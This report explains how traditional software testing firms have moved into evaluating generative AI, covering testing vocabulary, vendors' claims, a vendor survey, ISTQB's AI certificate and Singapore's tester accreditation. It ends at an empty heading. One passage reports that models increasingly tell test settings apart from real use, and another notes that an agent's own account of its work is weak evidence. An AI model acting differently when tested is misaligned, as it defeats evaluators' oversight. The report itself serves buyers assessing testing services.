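# Traditional software testing firms in AI model evaluation

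## Software testing, model evaluation and the terms both use

Software testing checks whether a program does what it should. Many organisations hand part of it to outside companies, known as quality assurance (QA) outsourcing firms. These firms now also offer to evaluate generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, and the applications that other companies build on it. They use a routine and a vocabulary that testers developed for programs with predictable output, and a buyer needs to understand both before judging how far they apply to AI.

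Most of that vocabulary appears in the *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the foundation text of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certification bodies use to set examinations for testers. ISTQB distinguishes testing, which examines a product, from quality assurance, which deals with the process used to make it, though people often use the terms interchangeably. By that definition, a QA outsourcing firm sells testing, despite its name. The reason to hire outside testers is that they tend to notice different kinds of failure than developers do, though they work at some distance from the people who know the code.

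### A conventional test, from requirement to rerun

A bank might hire a firm to test its online form for sending money before release. One requirement is that a customer may send any amount from £1.00 to £5,000.00 in a single transfer, and that the form must reject every other amount and leave the balance unchanged.

Testers begin with a test plan, which sets out what they will test, how, who will do it and what counts as passing. According to ISTQB, a typical plan also covers assumptions, risks, budget, schedule and exit criteria, which are the conditions for declaring the work finished. One criterion might be that the testers have run every planned test and no serious defect remains open. Running out of money can also be a valid exit criterion if the stakeholders have reviewed and accepted the risk of going live.

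The form should accept any whole-pence amount from £1.00 to £5,000.00, which makes 499,901 amounts, too many to test individually. Testers therefore use equivalence partitioning. They divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and test one member of each, assuming that if £200 goes through, £300 will too. The groups here are amounts that are too small, allowed and too large. Because developers often make mistakes at the limits, testers also try the values on either side of each one: £0.99, £1.00, £5,000.00 and £5,000.01.

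Coverage is the share of items on such a list that testers have tested at least once. A tester who tries £200 and £9,000 but nothing below £1.00 has covered two groups out of three, or 67%. Coverage measures how much of their own list the testers have tested, so a form can still be broken at full coverage. ISTQB's first principle of testing is that tests can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none.

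A test case is one input, the conditions under which the tester gives it, and the expected result. In one of the bank's cases, the customer has £6,000 in the account and enters a transfer of £5,000.00. The form should accept it and the balance should fall to £1,000. The tester works out this expected result from the requirement and a subtraction, which together serve as the test oracle, the means of judging whether an observed output is correct.

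A tester enters a transfer of 5,000, and the form rejects it as too large because a developer wrote "less than 5,000" where the requirement was "at most 5,000". ISTQB calls the developer's slip an error, the wrong comparison in the code a defect, and the rejected transfer a failure. In day-to-day work, "defect" also means the logged record of a departure from required behaviour, with its severity and status. From here on, "defect" has this broader sense, because a tester can log an AI system's bad answer without knowing of any flaw in the code behind it.

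The tester's defect report lists the version of the form, the test environment, the steps, the expected and actual results, the severity, and a status such as open, deferred or closed. A developer reproduces the failure, finds the comparison and adds the missing character. The tester then reruns the failed case to confirm the fix.

Testers then do one more rerun, because a fix can break something else, perhaps the rule for scheduled payments. The firm keeps a regression suite, a stored set of test cases that testers run after each change to see whether anything has become worse. Such suites grow with every release, so firms usually automate them. They also depend on careful version records, which let a tester return to an earlier state of the software and reproduce an old result.

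The form can now meet its requirement and still fail the bank's customers if many of them need to pay £6,000 deposits. Verification checks software against its requirements, and validation checks it against what people need. AI researchers use both terms too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

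### How a language model produces text

Developers of conventional software write out the steps that lead from input to output. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) explains that most AI systems instead respond from patterns they have extracted from data. A large language model (LLM) is one such system, trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next.

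The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software around it then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the text so far is "Your transfer should arrive" and the model gives "today" a probability of 0.6, "tomorrow" 0.3 and "within" 0.1. About six runs in ten will continue with "today", and the probabilities for all later tokens depend on which word was drawn.

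The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. If a reply has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability of the whole reply is about 0.08, so about 92% of runs would produce a different one. Many of the differences would be harmless rewordings, but replacing "today" with "tomorrow" could change what a customer is promised.

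Sampling settings affect which token the model picks. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to come up, and top-k sampling discards all but the K most likely tokens. Common values of K are 40 to 100, according to the vendor Future AGI. For a tester, these settings are part of the test case's conditions, just as the £6,000 in the account was.

### Evaluating a model and testing an application

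A model evaluation, or eval, measures what a trained model does. OpenAI's *Working with evals*, a guide for developers, builds one for a small task: sorting IT support tickets into hardware, software or other. The test data pairs each ticket with a label from a person, so that a complaint about a dead monitor carries "Hardware" and a question about restaurants in Cleveland carries "Other". The model labels every ticket, and a grader, here a simple text comparison, checks each output for an exact match. (OpenAI scheduled the hosted platform in the guide for shutdown on 30 November 2026, but the design does not depend on it.)

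In software testing terms, each labelled ticket is a test case and the grader is the oracle. This task is easy to grade because only three outputs are allowed and a person has already picked the right one for each ticket. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* uses a harder example, a tool that writes a company's motto and chooses its colours, where no single answer is correct.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The white paper *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”* (2025) criticises the heavy reliance on these fixed sets now that generative AI has spread through healthcare, finance and education. Benchmarks are controlled and repeatable, but their questions differ from those that, for example, a bank's customers ask.

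They also do not encounter a model on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and an AI system as an application that combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collects a range of competing definitions, so a testing contract should state which components it covers.

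Suppose the bank adds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about accounts and transfers, using a model rented from its developer. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides applications like this into three layers. The outer shell is ordinary software: the chat window, the link to account records and the rules for retrying when a service times out. The middle layer composes the prompt, which is the full text sent to the model. It combines the customer's question, the bank's standing instructions, passages from its policy documents and the conversation so far. The third layer, the core, is the model itself.

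Conventional tests work directly on the shell. In the middle layer, testers can still check the logic, but they must also judge the meaning of the text. The core needs statistical evaluation. Faults also pass between layers, and testing each layer alone may miss them. Ma and colleagues describe a formatting error in the shell that spoils the prompt and so causes a sound model to produce a bad answer.

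A good score for the model is therefore weak evidence about the chatbot. The model's score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model during a test, and OpenAI reports that the choice of harness can materially change what an evaluator measures. For agents, AI systems that take actions over several steps, Microsoft advises testing the complete flow from the user's input to the final response, including document retrieval and tool use. OpenAI calls evals for one organisation's product or workflow "contextual evals" and says that definitive processes for building them have not yet emerged.

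### Testing AI and testing with AI

A firm that has an LLM draft boundary-value tests for the transfer form is testing with AI. It is still testing the form, and the expected results are as well defined as before. A firm that checks whether the chatbot gives customers the right transfer limit is testing AI. Firms sell both services under similar names, and the names of the certificates are almost as similar. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues list "AI Testing" and "Testing with Generative AI" as separate specialist subjects within the ISTQB scheme.

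A firm can test an AI system and use AI as a testing tool in the same job, for instance when it uses one model to grade another's replies. This report covers only the testing of AI systems, whatever tools the testers use.

### The chatbot in place of the form

The bank's requirement is easy to extend to the chatbot, which should tell customers who ask that a single transfer cannot exceed £5,000. A tester writes a case in which a customer with £6,000 in the account asks whether a £5,200 payment to the landlord can go out today. The expected result is a reply that gives the limit. But if the reply also suggests sending £5,000 first and £200 afterwards, the tester cannot tell from the requirement whether that is good service or a way around a fraud control.

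Ma and colleagues observe that testing theory rests on reproducibility, controllability and predictability. Ordinary software can also fall short of these, for example when several processes run at once, but engineers can usually control that variation. The transfer-form test relied on six narrower assumptions, all of which hold less reliably for the chatbot.

1. *Testers know the right answer before they run the test.* Many replies to the landlord question are acceptable and some are debatable, a difficulty that Dussa-Zieger and colleagues discuss as the test oracle problem.
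2. *The same input gives the same output.* OpenAI's *Text generation*, its guide to prompting, describes model output as non-deterministic, so a reply that was right this morning may be wrong this afternoon.
3. *Inputs fall into groups that behave alike.* Small rewordings that keep the meaning can change the quality of a reply substantially, as Ma and colleagues point out, so one neatly typed question cannot safely stand for all the others.
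4. *The version under test stays the same.* Developers update the models behind chatbots periodically, and OpenAI recommends tying an application to a dated snapshot because even snapshots from one model family can give different results.
5. *A fault has a place where someone can fix it.* A wrong limit might come from an old policy document, a clumsy instruction, a failed search or the model itself, where there is no comparison sign to correct.
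6. *The system behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.* Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

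## Which testing firms have moved into AI, and what they sell

Four kinds of company offer testing for AI systems such as chatbots: specialist QA outsourcing firms, crowdtesting companies, large IT services groups and makers of testing tools. All four began with ordinary software. Some firms in these groups now test AI, others only use AI to do their testing, and several do both under one brand.

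### Four kinds of supplier

Specialist outsourcers sell the time of trained testers. Qualitest's *Service Definition Document* (2026), a brochure for British public-sector buyers, lists about 7,000 engineers and 568 active customers. Such firms can apply the routine that worked for the bank's transfer form, with its test plans, regression suites and defect records, to the ordinary software around a model. TestFort's *An Integrated QA Engagement for a Complex, High-Risk Data Platform* describes a job of this kind, in which one team ran functional, performance and security tests. The team also checked the AI's output, red-teamed the language model and tried prompt injection (slipping instructions into the input to override the owner's). Having one team do all this makes sense because faults pass between layers. Outsourcers may lack people who can design a statistical evaluation, or who know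 enough about lending or medicine to tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

Crowdtesting companies pay a large pool of outside testers who use their own devices, languages and settings. Global App Testing has 120,000 of them in more than 190 markets, and they look for problems such as failed local payments and translation errors. A crowd testing a chatbot also asks the same question in many different ways. G2's *Global App Testing Reviews*, a digest of customer reviews, reports that customers like the speed but complain about inconsistent testers and uneven bug reports. A developer who gets a vague report about a payment form loses some time but can still rerun the test to see what happened. With a chatbot's reply, the tester's grade is often the measurement itself, so inconsistent grading directly affects the result.

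Large IT services and consulting groups know their clients' industries and systems. That knowledge is worth paying for because the risks to test for vary with the application. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on a Singapore trial of outside testing for real AI applications, found that risk assessment depends heavily on the use, with less tolerance for error in a clinical tool than in a customer service chatbot. What these groups do in practice is harder to find out. PwC's *Responsible AI and model testing* argues for testing throughout a system's life, and Accenture, Capgemini and Wipro appear as partners in TestMu AI's *TestMu Conference 2026* (2026), but a buyer can learn little from advice and conference partnerships about how a group would test a chatbot. If a group also built or integrated the application it offers to test, the buyer should ask who would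 do the testing.

Tool makers sell software that runs tests, and the client's own staff or an outsourcer operates it. The strength of these tools is volume, since they can send a chatbot thousands of questions after every change, even overnight. The buyer usually still has to decide what a good reply looks like.

These suppliers compete with companies that have only ever tested AI. *Trustworthy AI Won't Scale Without A New Quality Playbook*, by Forrester, a firm that advises technology buyers, credits testing vendors with test management, automation and reporting. It credits the AI specialists with judging prompts and responses, checking document retrieval, detecting invented facts and red teaming. Forrester expects the two markets to converge, but for now their advertised services differ. On the British government's purchasing site, Advai, one of the specialists, offers uncertainty quantification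 (estimating how far off a measured result could be) and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Qualitest's *Testing and Quality Assurance* listing for AI systems on the same site includes bias testing and automated model testing, but not uncertainty quantification or safety cases.

### Why the firms moved

AI threatens some of the work these companies used to sell. According to Forrester's *Beyond The Wave*, customers have for years automated only about 25% of their tests, and a new generation of tools could raise that share. Forrester spoke to 37 enterprise customers of those tools and found real progress but uneven adoption. Much of what remains unautomated is manual testing, which outsourcers and crowdtesting companies sell by the hour or by the project. Global App Testing admits that AI "is making basic functional coverage cheaper", but says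 it cannot replace human judgement of the user's experience. Toolmakers stand to benefit from the same change. Technion's *Warm Congratulations to Prof. Eran Yahav on Tabnine’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that Tricentis, a large American toolmaker, bought the AI coding company Tabnine in August 2026.

AI has also created new demand for testing. Forrester observes that companies are putting AI into production faster than they can show it is safe, reliable or even useful. Many have never run a red-teaming exercise and would rather hire someone who has.

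Calcalist's *QualityAI to hire 100 employees in Israel despite AI-driven QA layoffs*, a newspaper report of 28 June 2026, says the Israeli security company Check Point had recently disbanded its QA department, laying off some of the staff and reassigning others. Meanwhile, QualityAI, formerly Qualitest, was hiring 100 people in Israel, where 1,500 of its roughly 7,000 employees work. It planned to approach testers among the 1,000 or so people let go by the website builder Wix. The firm said it was hiring because organisations adopting AI need help to plan, monitor and verify it.

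The vacancies fit that explanation only loosely, because they are mostly for conventional jobs. Calcalist lists software testers, cloud testing specialists, automation specialists and testers for SAP, a widely used suite of business software. The hiring is decent evidence that companies still want human testers, but it does little to show that QualityAI was building a workforce to evaluate AI.

### From Qualitest to QualityAI

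Qualitest announced its new name, QualityAI, on 17 June 2026. In the press release, the firm calls itself an "AI-first quality engineering partner" and reports working with some of the world's largest developers of AI models (QualityAI, 2026). It also reports that using its AI tools to test software can speed up testing by up to six times. The release names no client for whom the firm has evaluated an AI system and gives no method or result.

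The January brochure is more useful because it contains case studies. Its catalogue lists model testing and generative AI testing alongside the use of AI in ordinary testing, under the heading "QE for AI and AI for QE" (QE stands for quality engineering). The only client it names for AI assurance is NHS England, which runs England's health service. NHS England wanted to be ready to assure AI products as they arrived. Qualitest provided "data scientists in test", strategy papers, and documentation on where defects can enter a machine learning system and what checks each stage needs. The case study lists a toolkit, documents and strategies as results, but reports no test of any particular AI system.

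The same case appears again eleven slides later in nearly the same words, with the client now described as a "publicly funded healthcare system in England", so a buyer counting case studies would count it twice.

Other cases with AI in the title are about conventional testing rather than testing AI systems. For a maker of capital markets software, Qualitest fed about 18,000 past test results into Qualisense, its own machine learning tool, and found that 77% of the tests accounted for 96% of the failures. For an American retailer, Qualitest found that only 4% of 30,000 automated test cases were catching defects. Both findings could save a client money.

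The brochure's conventional testing cases are also much more exact than the NHS England case, which gives no numbers. In one for the Ministry of Justice, Qualitest cut a regression run from two days to five hours.

In one marketplace listing, Qualitest offers to increase AI model accuracy "by up to 25%", and another listing has a figure of 35% for an unnamed client. Neither gives the starting accuracy or makes clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If a model was right 60% of the time, a 25% relative increase would take it to 75%, while a gain of 25 percentage points would take it to 85%. Testing only measures accuracy, and raising it means changing the model. In the second listing, Qualitest offers to help refine the client's model as well as test it. The price in the first listing is £95 "a unit a day", and a buyer would have to ask what a unit is before comparing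 that with the £360 to £810 a person a day that 2i Testing, another British QA firm, charges for its AI quality service.

Qualitest's *Model Evaluation* page lists metrics and checks including red teaming, bias audits, monitoring after release, and scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how far a reply's wording overlaps with a reference text. The list is reasonable, but the page gives no worked evaluation or thresholds, so a buyer can see what the firm might measure but not whether it can do so well. The older business also continues under the new name, QualityAI. Tricentis' *Partner* page for QualityAI lists manual testing, managed crowd testing, assessments and test automation as the joint offer.

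### Crowds that judge replies

Applause, which runs a tester community called uTest, moved into AI earlier than most testing firms. In 2023 it began selling generative AI testing, with a community it put at 1.7 million people checking answers for accuracy, bias and inappropriate content. In the same announcement, it offered to collect training data for the models. Its *AI Testing Services* page now lists four services: evaluation and benchmarking, safety testing including red teaming, data collection, and testing of AI applications and agents.

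Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026) gives the best public example of this work. A credit card provider was building a chatbot to recommend restaurants to customers, and was struggling to move from a structured system to free conversation. The chatbot often ignored or misclassified the cuisine a customer asked for, and it misread words such as "fancy", "breakfast" and "romantic". After hearing from Applause's testers, the provider delayed the release.

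In this example, people tested an AI application, found failures that matter to its users, and changed a business decision. A crowd is well placed to find such failures because no requirements document defines "romantic", and a tester in Lisbon may understand the word differently from a tester in Leeds. Applause does not disclose the client, the number of conversations, or the share that went wrong, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the chatbot was or whether it later improved.

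Applause's crowd of testers can include experts. One client, a financial technology company, has a product that writes month-end reports for chief financial officers (CFOs). Applause found 30 CFOs in its community to help judge where the model did well and where it needed more work, which an ordinary QA team would struggle to do. Applause also publishes an outline of its grading method, in which several AI models score each reply and human experts audit a sample.

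Global App Testing launched a service called AI GroundTruth on 3 March 2026. Global App Testing (2026) advertised it as the "first ever human-centred GenAI evaluation service", though Applause had been selling human checks of generative AI for about three years. TechIntelPro's *Global App Testing Launches AI GroundTruth for Real Human GenAI Evaluation* (2026), a reprint of a company release, describes a workforce of more than 120,000 professional evaluators in over 190 countries. Those figures match the firm's existing crowd, so the evaluators are probably the same testers under a new title. That need not be a problem, since finding a rude or baffling reply in Thai mainly takes someone who speaks Thai, but a buyer has reason to ask what training the testers had for the new task.

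In the release's only result, an unnamed conversational AI platform used the service before launching in Southeast Asia and found 18 "cultural misalignments" and three "critical trust-breaking moments". The company says this brought the launch forward by six weeks. The figure of 18 is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations were tested. If each misalignment appeared in a different conversation, 18 in 200 would be a failure rate of 9%, and 18 in 20,000 would be 0.09%. A chatbot with a 9% failure rate is probably unfit to launch, while one with a rate of 0.09% might be fine, depending on what the misalignments were.

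### LambdaTest, TestMu AI and Agent Assurance

LambdaTest, which rented out computers and browsers on which clients could run their tests, became TestMu AI in January 2026. *LambdaTest Undergoes Rebrand to TestMu AI* (Smith, 2026) describes the renamed platform as offering AI agents that plan and write tests for databases, interfaces and apps, and a cloud service to run them. The company's main offer at the time was therefore testing with AI, and evaluating AI systems was among its plans for the future.

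TestMu AI (2026) announced Agent Assurance on 18 August. One part evaluates agents that talk to customers by chat, voice or video. Another tests agents that act on computer systems, for instance by writing files or calling other programs. TestMu AI argues that an agent's own account of what it did is the weakest available evidence, so the product checks for effects, such as whether a file changed on disk.

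When the product finds no evidence either way, it returns a third verdict, "unable to verify". It excludes those results from the pass rate and reports them separately as the "assurance gap". Suppose a test has 100 criteria, and the agent meets 70, fails 10 and leaves 20 unverifiable. The pass rate is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, with a gap of 20. The true figure could be anywhere from 70%, if the agent failed all 20, to 90%, if it met them all. Buyers can work out this range because the gap is published, and few suppliers report results as candidly.

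For agents that appear on video, however, the product counts any criterion it cannot confirm from the recording as not met, so the same 100 criteria would give a pass rate of 70%. A buyer can compare pass rates from the two parts of the product only after converting one to the other's rule.

TestMu AI also advertises that clients don't have to write any tests, because its product infers what an agent does from the code and generates a test suite. This saves a lot of labour, but the code reflects what developers built, which may differ from what the bank or its customers need. Adonis Celestine, who leads automation at Applause, makes a related point about letting AI write test scripts. Applause benefits from the argument because it sells human testing, but Celestine is right that a good human tester also questions the requirements, and that a team that automates everything can skip that step.

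As of the August announcement, the part for customer-facing agents was on general sale and the part for agents that act on systems was in early access. The announcement names no client and gives no results from a client's agent.

### The overlap with data labelling

AI developers were paying other companies to have people label data and grade model outputs long before testing firms took an interest in chatbots. Some of this work is for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method in which people compare replies and choose the better one, and the developer uses their choices to train the model. A tester who grades a chatbot does very similar work, and could even compare the same replies under the same instructions, but the grades go into a report about the model instead of being used to train it.

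Testing and labelling companies now sell to each other's customers. Telus Digital, a labelling company with more than a million annotators and linguists, offers output evaluation and model testing alongside RLHF. DataForce, another labelling company, lists chatbot testing and response ranking in its entry on LetzData, a Luxembourg website. *Setting AI Safety Benchmarks with Red Teaming*, from the outsourcing company TaskUs, describes how the company attacked a language model during its development, for a client it calls "an open engineering group".

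Qualitest, a testing firm, sells labelling as a separate service on the British government site, under the title *AI Data Services for AI algorithms and models*. Its own *AI Data Services* page lists annotation, RLHF, model evaluation and red teaming in one catalogue. For generative AI annotation, the firm highlights a cost reduction of over 45% and 30 to 40% faster throughput. Both matter to a client buying training data in bulk, but neither measures whether the grades were right. The size of the workforce is also unclear. Qualitest cites about 7,000 engineers in its brochure, over 11,000 data contributors in an article on data infrastructure, and more than 1.5 million "consultants" on the data services page. These are presumably different groups with very different ties to the firm, and a buyer needs to know which group would do the work.

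The overlap benefits buyers of tests because labelling companies have years of practice at getting large numbers of people to apply the same grading rules. The risk is that the same supplier provides both the training data and the test. If test questions get into the training data, the model can do well on them without having improved at anything else. Even if the questions stay separate, graders who follow the same guidelines for both jobs may miss the same faults in both, and so approve the faulty replies they taught the model to give. Qualitest calls itself neutral because it builds no models and does not reuse clients' data. This protects a client's secrets but does not separate training work from testing work for the same client.

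Secrecy about data labelling may also help explain why testing firms name so few clients. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, found that AI developers rarely disclose which intermediaries do their data work. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta all refused to tell SOMO or others which annotation services they used. A testing firm that names no clients may have clients who require confidentiality. If so, it should still be able to show a redacted report.

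### What Applause's survey can show

Much of what the industry says about demand is based on surveys by firms that hope to meet that demand. A prominent example is Applause's 2026 report, released on 15 April. In February and March, Applause surveyed members of its uTest community and other people working in software development, QA, product management, AI and data science. It reports more than 1,000 respondents, but the number varies by question, from 607 on who carries out red teaming to 1,967 on why projects fail. Applause does not explain the larger figure. A separate consumer survey had over 4,000 respondents.

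The main figures from the professionals, some of them from Applause's press release, are these.

| What respondents reported about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| Has released AI features | 54.5% |
| Switched off live AI features in the past year because costs outweighed value | 44.1% |
| Uses people to evaluate AI output | 61% |
| Uses LLM judges | 33% |
| Uses human-led red teaming | 39% |
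| Uses automated red teaming | 23% |
| Has no dedicated budget for AI testing | 9.9% |

Among consumers, 40% had encountered AI hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), up from 32% in 2025, and 46% said AI had misunderstood their prompts.

Several of the questions got 1,097 answers, which would give a margin of error of about three percentage points either way if the sample were random. But the sample leans towards people who have joined a crowdtesting community, and Applause does not publish how many of the respondents had. The bias should be worst for questions about crowdtesting itself. According to the press release, nearly three-quarters of AI developers use crowdtesting to check accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use a product. If 90% of uTest members and 50% of everyone else would say so, a sample split evenly between the two groups would show 70%,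 whatever its size.

Some of the reporting also goes beyond what the survey asked. According to the press release, "more than half of AI initiatives still fail to reach full production", and QA Financial, a trade publication for testers in banking, repeated this. In the survey, 52.1% of respondents said that half or fewer of their own organisation's projects had reached full production. Applause could work out the share of these organisations' projects that had done so only if it also knew how many projects each organisation had. The report also presents the 54.5% as progress from the year before, when 72.3% of respondents said that their organisation was working on AI, but the two figures come from different questions.

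The survey shows that many professionals have shipped AI features, that many have withdrawn some, and that human evaluation is common among people close to the testing trade. It cannot show how common any of this is among companies in general. It also cannot show whether buying outside testing reduces failures, because Applause did not compare companies that bought it with those that did not.

### Questions for a first meeting

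A buyer can usually find out in half an hour whether a firm tests AI or only uses AI to test other software. With the questions below, the buyer asks for material that a firm with real experience will have ready.

1. *Which AI system did you test, and which version?* If the answer is a regression suite, a website or a set of past test results, the firm was testing with AI. If it is a strategy document, the firm was advising.
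2. *Can you show us one failure from that job?* A redacted record is enough, provided it has the input, the reply, the reason the reply was wrong and how often the problem came back when testers repeated the input.
3. *Out of how many?* Eighteen problems mean little until the firm says how many conversations it examined and how it chose them.
4. *Who decided that a reply was unacceptable?* The answer should identify the people or the models that did the grading, and explain what happened when they disagreed.
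5. *Which parts of this service can we buy today?* Early access and plans for next year should appear separately in the quotation.
6. *Do you also supply training data or graders for this model?* If so, the firm should explain how it keeps the test questions, and preferably the people, apart from that work.

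## Checking a tester's qualifications

A firm that can answer those questions will probably also have certificates to show. Some credentials belong to individual testers, who earn them by passing an exam. Others belong to the firm, which earns them by passing an outside body's review of its methods, staff and records. A certified tester can leave for another job, and an accredited firm can assign its least experienced people, so a buyer needs to know who holds each credential and how they earned it.

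### The ISTQB certificate in AI testing

The obvious credential for a tester with a background in ordinary software testing is ISTQB's Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI). ISTQB released version 2.0 of the syllabus on 17 April 2026. The previous version dates from October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

In the new version, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues removed the chapter on testing with AI, which now has its own certificate, CT-GenAI. They also shortened the general introduction to AI, reduced the material on performance metrics and dropped test environments. The syllabus went from 11 chapters to seven and the course from four days to three, according to ISTQB's question-and-answer page, *CT-AI Version 2.0*. Dropping test environments is a loss for anyone testing an application. The environment for the bank's chatbot includes the model snapshot, the policy documents and the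 account records, and a tester who sets up any of these wrongly is testing a different chatbot from the one the bank uses.

The main addition is material on generative AI. Most of it is in a chapter that takes up 195 of the course's 1,170 minutes and also covers test oracles, test levels and risk. Red teaming gets the most practical treatment. Students learn to assemble a varied team, give it access to the system in a safe environment, and prompt the system in search of weaknesses, often over long conversations. The team then analyses the failures and turns them into datasets that developers can use to fix the system.

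The syllabus explains why a single wrong answer reveals little about a system whose output varies. It also shows how the required margin of error determines the number of test cases, with a worked example that needs 601. A note says candidates will not have to do such calculations in the exam.

The course has one exercise on a language model. Students ask the model to write boundary-value tests, like those for the transfer form, and they check whether the tests are correct and complete. This is a sensible first exercise, but it avoids the test oracle problem, because boundary-value tests have right answers. The exam does not cover the exercises.

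Much of the rest covers models that an organisation trains itself, such as classifiers. Students spend 180 minutes on testing input data, including whether the training data is representative and correctly labelled. This helps a bank that builds its own fraud detector, but a bank that rents a language model usually cannot inspect the training data.

A buyer who sees CT-AI on a tester's CV should ask which version it was, because ISTQB still treats version 1.0 certificates as valid and people can sit the version 1.0 exam in English until 21 April 2027. Firms may also advertise "accredited" ISTQB training. This means only that the course follows the syllabus, and it doesn't accredit the people who took it.

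### What the exam asks

Candidates have an hour to answer 40 multiple-choice questions worth 44 points, and ISTQB sets the pass mark at 29. They must already hold the foundation certificate, but they need no experience of AI.

ASTQB, the American member board, has published a full set of 40 practice questions, *ISTQB Certified Tester AI Testing v2.0 Sample Exam Questions*. Only three are about generative AI. One is about the biggest problem with generative AI, and the wrong answers include that it "cannot create realistic text yet". Another is about how people usually evaluate its output, and the correct answer is a phrase from the syllabus, "correctness, coherence, creativity".

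The third question describes a red-teaming exercise on a chatbot that advises university applicants. The team has found inputs that make the chatbot tell some applicants they are too stupid to study. Candidates choose whether the team should next abandon the product, repeat the test from the faculty's perspective, use the inputs to correct the system, or have a second team run the same tests. Most people could pick the right answer without any training, because the team has already done the difficult part of red teaming, which is finding those inputs.

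The syllabus has 43 learning objectives. Candidates need to understand the material for 39 of them and apply it for the other four. The sample exam has one two-point question on each of those four. In one, candidates calculate a model's precision, which is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The model made 75 positive predictions and 50 were correct, so the answer is 66.7%.

A candidate could get all four application questions and every question on generative AI wrong and still score 34, five points above the pass mark. ISTQB's real exams may have a slightly different mix of questions, but they follow the same objectives.

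Passing the ISTQB exam is decent evidence that a tester knows the vocabulary and has met the main ideas, including why one good reply proves little. It doesn't show that the tester can evaluate a language model, because candidates don't have to write a prompt, decide whether a borderline reply is acceptable, or work out how many replies to collect. ISTQB advertises that certificate holders should be able to "design and execute test cases for machine learning systems", but an exam of this kind can't establish that.

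### The dispute over multiple-choice certification

Testers argued about such exams long before language models. The best-known critics are the context-driven testers, among them Cem Kaner and James Bach, who hold that the value of any testing practice depends on the project. Since the early 2000s they have argued that testing is a skill of investigation, and that a multiple-choice exam mostly measures whether someone has memorised one organisation's terms. They also object that employers use the certificate to filter applicants, which shuts out good testers who never took the exam and rewards people who are good at exams.

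Defenders reply that a foundation certificate is meant to show basic knowledge, and that a shared vocabulary helps when testers from several companies work on one project. They can also point to questions that a candidate who had only memorised the definitions might well get wrong. In one of the American board's samples, a system predicts the width of tree rings from annual rainfall, and candidates must choose the right metamorphic test (a test of how the output should change when the input does). The answer is to vary the rainfall and see whether the predicted width changes.

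The reply is a fair defence of the exam, but it does not help a buyer who needs someone to test a chatbot. Passing also requires only modest knowledge. With no penalty for wrong answers, a candidate who knows the answers to questions worth 24 of the 44 points and guesses the rest from four options each will gain five more points on average, which is enough to pass. The format is also particularly unsuited to this subject, because every exam question has one answer that the examiners settled beforehand, unlike the bank customer's question about paying the landlord. Testers need practice at judging replies to questions like that, and a buyer can only find out whether they are good at it by watching them do it.

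### Singapore's accreditation of testing firms

In May 2026, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, a scheme for firms. The programme came about because there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm and businesses found it hard to identify capable ones, according to the country's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026).

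AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that the programme launched on 14 October with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. In May, AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) had named these five as interested, along with a sixth firm, Asenion, which is not in the first group.

Four of the five are AI specialists, and the fifth is an audit and consulting group. QualityAI, Applause and Global App Testing are not among them, and no QA outsourcing firm appears to have joined so far. Their absence is only weak evidence about their competence, because the scheme is a few weeks old and applicants must commit to doing business in Singapore. But a buyer who wants an accredited tester cannot yet hire one of the large testing firms.

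Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check each testing service a firm says it offers against published guidelines, such as IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. They also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work, and at whether its declared business matches what it can do. Applicants must sell testing as a service, so a company that only licenses a testing tool cannot apply.

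Accreditation covers specific competencies. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that it does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. A buyer therefore needs to check what a firm's accreditation covers as well as whether the firm is on the list. A firm accredited to test whether a chatbot invents facts may not be accredited to test agents that move money.

Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply for renewal. That term is sensible for a field that changes so quickly, and the renewal requirement is much stricter than ISTQB's treatment of its 2021 certificates.

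The AI Verify Foundation also states that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe. The scheme does not cover new risks that emerge later, differences between the tested system and the deployed one, risks from connecting to other companies' systems, or any changes after the assessment. For example, if the bank's chatbot draws on account records from an outside supplier, a fault in that connection could give a customer the wrong balance. If the bank switches to a newer model a month after the test, the old assessment does not apply to the new model.

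The scheme charges no fees, which keeps the cost of applying low for small specialists. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers, so it assesses firms while trying to help their market grow. A buyer should treat its introductions as a shortlist and still check each firm.

### CREST's two AI schemes

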